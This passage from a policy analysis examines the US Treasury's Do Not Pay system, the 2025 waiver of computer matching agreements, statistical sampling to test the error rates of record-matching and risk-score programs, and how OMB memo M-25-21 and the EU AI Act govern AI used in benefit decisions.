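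The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) reports that Treasury also runs analytics projects that assign risk or confidence scores to payments. One type identifies the payments most likely to go to someone who has died. Do Not Pay can therefore produce scores as well as records.

The 2019 law lets Treasury, in consultation with the budget office, waive the requirement for matching agreements. Until 2025, agencies had to request such a waiver. On March 25, 2025, President Trump directed Treasury to use this power to reduce administrative barriers (White House, *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, 2025). The budget office's director set the terms that August in memorandum M-25-32 (Vought, *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, 2025). Treasury then issued a waiver that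 runs from September 10, 2025 to September 10, 2029 (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay*, 2025).

The waiver covers any match that uses a Do Not Pay database only to check eligibility before a payment or award and to recover related money. It applies to most kinds of grants, benefits and contracts, but not to salaries or travel. Agencies don't have to apply for it. They do have to sign a data sharing agreement with Treasury, which has a shorter list of required contents:

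| Item in a matching agreement | Required in the data sharing agreement? |
|---|---|
| Purpose and legal authority | No |
| Justification and estimated savings | No |
| Description of the records | Yes, but not their number or the dates of the match |
| Procedures for warning applicants and recipients | No |
| Procedures for verifying hits | Yes |
| Destruction of the records that the match creates | Partly |
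| Security | Yes |
| Limits on copying and passing on records | Yes |
| Rules for using and returning records | Yes |
| Accuracy assessments | No |
| GAO's access to records | No |

These are minimum contents, and agencies can add the missing items. The 18-month limit also no longer applies. Without a matching agreement, the board has nothing to approve, so the savings test that comes with approval no longer applies either. The board still seems to have a duty to review matching programs every year, because Vought leaves the rest of the Privacy Act in force.

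Vought expressly preserves the requirements to verify hits independently and to give the person notice and a chance to contest the findings. Agencies must still report each matching program to Congress, publish it in the *Federal Register* with a 30-day comment period, and train the officials involved every year. Treasury must also stop supplying data to an agency if it has reason to believe the agency is skipping verification. But Treasury no longer gets a certificate of compliance each time an agreement comes up for renewal, so it has lost a regular occasion to ask about compliance.

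The memorandum also warns agencies not to arrange their matching to avoid the Privacy Act. Vought notes that the Act can still cover a match that uses only some of a system's records. This is hard to reconcile with Homeland Security's position that the Act applies only when an agency matches a whole system.

### What happens after a Do Not Pay hit

The Congressional Research Service explains that a hit in Do Not Pay does not itself stop a payment. The paying agency decides, and it may have good reasons to pay anyway. For example, a contractor barred from new federal work can still collect a Social Security pension. The Defense Department reported that most of its matches were false positives, such as when a vendor's taxpayer number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number.

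An agency can, however, arrange for its own payments to stop automatically. The Office of Personnel Management does this when Treasury finds what it considers a conclusive match with a death record. Treasury has also introduced a government-wide check at the moment of payment. It announced in July 2026 that it had returned payments linked to deceased people to the requesting agencies for review before any money went out.

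The system should return the payment if the payee is dead. But if the payee is alive and was expecting a benefit, returning it before anyone has verified the death comes close to the suspension that the Matching Act forbids. A board can waive verification only for identities and benefit amounts, so it cannot waive it for a death record. The agency would need to resolve such a case quickly, ideally before the payment was due.

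*Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026) reports that Treasury screened more than 2.3 billion records in fiscal 2026, compared with 641 million the year before. The new check at the time of payment covered 1.1 billion payments worth $3.7 trillion. It led Treasury to return about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, or roughly one payment in 81,000. Treasury has not reported how many of those payees turned out to be alive.

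The rise in sign-ups from about 4 to 99 percent of programs measures access, not use. In written testimony for Treasury, Miskell (2026) gives the 4 percent as the share of programs that had completed the legal requirements in fiscal 2024. But 48 of the 62 agencies that reported on their payments that year were already using the system in some way.

### Whether the waiver was a good idea

Miskell told Congress that agencies had underused Do Not Pay because of complex legal and administrative barriers, as well as their own lack of engagement. This is plausible, since Treasury offers much the same databases to everyone, so dozens of agencies were negotiating similar terms, and the boards hardly ever refused. Catching a bad payment before it goes out is also cheaper than trying to recover it. GAO reported that in 2024, a pilot that gave Do Not Pay fuller death records found $113.5 million in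 improper payments for $4.6 million in costs, or about $25 for every dollar spent.

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *New Do Not Pay Dataset Strengthens Program Ability to Prevent Improper Payments* makes Treasury's largest claim. It puts the suspected fraud and mistaken payments that agencies found, stopped or got back in fiscal 2025, with help from Treasury and its Do Not Pay system, at $11.7 billion. The waiver took effect less than three weeks before that year ended, so it can account for almost none of that money.

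Evidence also suggests that agreements were not the main obstacle. Agencies attributed $765.8 billion in overpayments between fiscal 2021 and 2024 to problems with data, and 73 percent of that to staff failing to look at data they could already use. Easier access doesn't solve that problem. Of the 48 agencies using Do Not Pay in fiscal 2024, 15 said it had not been effective in preventing improper payments for them.

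The waiver also has drawbacks. Agencies no longer have to record what is known about the data's accuracy, just as they begin to screen far more people with it. The public can still read a notice of each match, but Treasury's announcement of the waiver did not name the agencies or programs it would cover. Larger data flows also need good security. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that Treasury had not fully implemented its data protection controls, and that one employee of the cost-cutting team had access to three federal payment systems in early 2025.

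On balance, the case for simpler paperwork is good, but the waiver also removed items it should have kept. Treasury could assess the accuracy of each database once and attach the results to every data sharing agreement. This would cost agencies almost nothing, and their staff would know which hits to distrust.

### How many cases to check

An accuracy assessment needs a standard, but no numerical threshold defines the "high degree of confidence" that lets a board waive verification, or the "convincing evidence" that the Office of Management and Budget in 1991 wanted agencies to give boards.

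No amount of evidence could qualify a risk score, because a risk score, like a death record, is neither an identity nor a benefit amount. A program that links two records of the same person is a better candidate because it deals with identity. An agency could test such a program by checking a random sample of its links against new evidence and counting the errors.

If 1 percent of the links are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen links are all right is 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent for 299 links. So if an agency checks about 300 randomly chosen links and finds no errors, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent are wrong. After *n* checks without an error, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out an error rate of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

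A sample with a few errors can still support the 1 percent limit if it is larger:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The agency has to choose the sample size in advance. If it discards each sample that contains an error and draws another 299 cases until it finds none, the result is meaningless. Even an honest test can mislead, because if 20 agencies each tested a program with an error rate of exactly 1 percent, on average one of them would find no errors in 299 cases.

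The sample must also come from the cases the agency acts on. A random sample of all recipients would mostly contain people the program never flagged. For the risk model with 14 percent precision, a sample of 300 flagged people would include about 258 who owed nothing.

### When a test result expires

A clean sample describes one program, used on one population with one threshold. If any of these changes, the agency needs new evidence.

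Changing the threshold is the simplest case in which the error rate changes but the program itself does not. Suppose an agency accepts 10,000 links above its threshold, and 50 of them, or 0.5 percent, are wrong. It then lowers the threshold to catch more overpayments and gains 2,000 links, 200 of which are wrong. The error rate is now 250 out of 12,000, or 2.1 percent.

A program's overall error rate can change because its caseload changes, even if no one at the agency makes a decision. A program might link 0.5 percent of people with steady jobs to the wrong record, and 5 percent of people who often change jobs and addresses. If the second group makes up 2 percent of the caseload, the overall error rate is about 0.6 percent, but if a recession raises the group's share to 20 percent, the rate rises to 1.4 percent. Amsterdam had a problem of this sort when its model's bias reversed on new applications.

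A new version of a model needs its own test, even if the vendor calls it an improvement. Rerunning the old 300 cases helps because the agency already knows the answers. But the old version selected those cases, and the new version's mistakes may involve people the old one never selected.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 3 percent of recipients have names that officials transliterate in several ways, and the program links one in five of them to the wrong record. For everyone else, the error rate is 0.1 percent. The overall rate is then about 0.7 percent, which meets a 1 percent standard. A random sample of 300 recipients would include only about nine people from the group, and there is a 13 percent chance that all nine links would be correct. To draw a firm conclusion about the group, the agency would have to check about 300 of its members.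 A random sample would need around 10,000 people to include that many, so the agency should sample the group separately.

Small, regular samples can catch many of these changes. If an agency checks 50 cases a month and the error rate rises to 2 percent, the agency has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error in the first month and an 87 percent chance within two months. A single error doesn't prove that the program has got worse, but it gives the agency a reason to check more cases.

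### Newer rules for AI

The Matching Act doesn't require this kind of testing, but newer rules for AI come closer to requiring it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which applies to federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if an official is involved.

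An agency must test such a system under realistic conditions before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must monitor the system for changes in the model, the data or the setting, which are the main reasons a test result stops being valid. It must also train the staff who use the system and consult the people it affects. People harmed by a decision should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

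An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. This waiver is more demanding than the Do Not Pay waiver in one respect, because the officer must consider each system separately.

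Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. Agencies document their own compliance, however, and no outside body has to approve their test results. A model that only picks cases for investigation may also be exempt, if the agency decides that its output isn't a principal basis for what follows. The memorandum doesn't cover state agencies that run federal benefit programs. The budget office can also replace these rules without Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced a 2024 version.

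The EU's AI Act, which is backed by fines, classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A developer can avoid this classification by showing that the system does only a minor or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. A risk score for individual recipients would almost certainly count as profiling.

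The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and declare how accurate the system is. For benefit systems, the developer generally assesses its own compliance, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The authority using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell people that it is using the system on them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system.

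Neither set of rules includes a general duty to confirm the facts about a person before cutting her benefit. The EU law comes closest in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Congress required something similar for benefit matches in 1988, but the EU duty does not cover benefits.

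The high-risk duties for benefit systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them until December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. Meanwhile, European recipients can rely on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, which the SCHUFA ruling strengthened.
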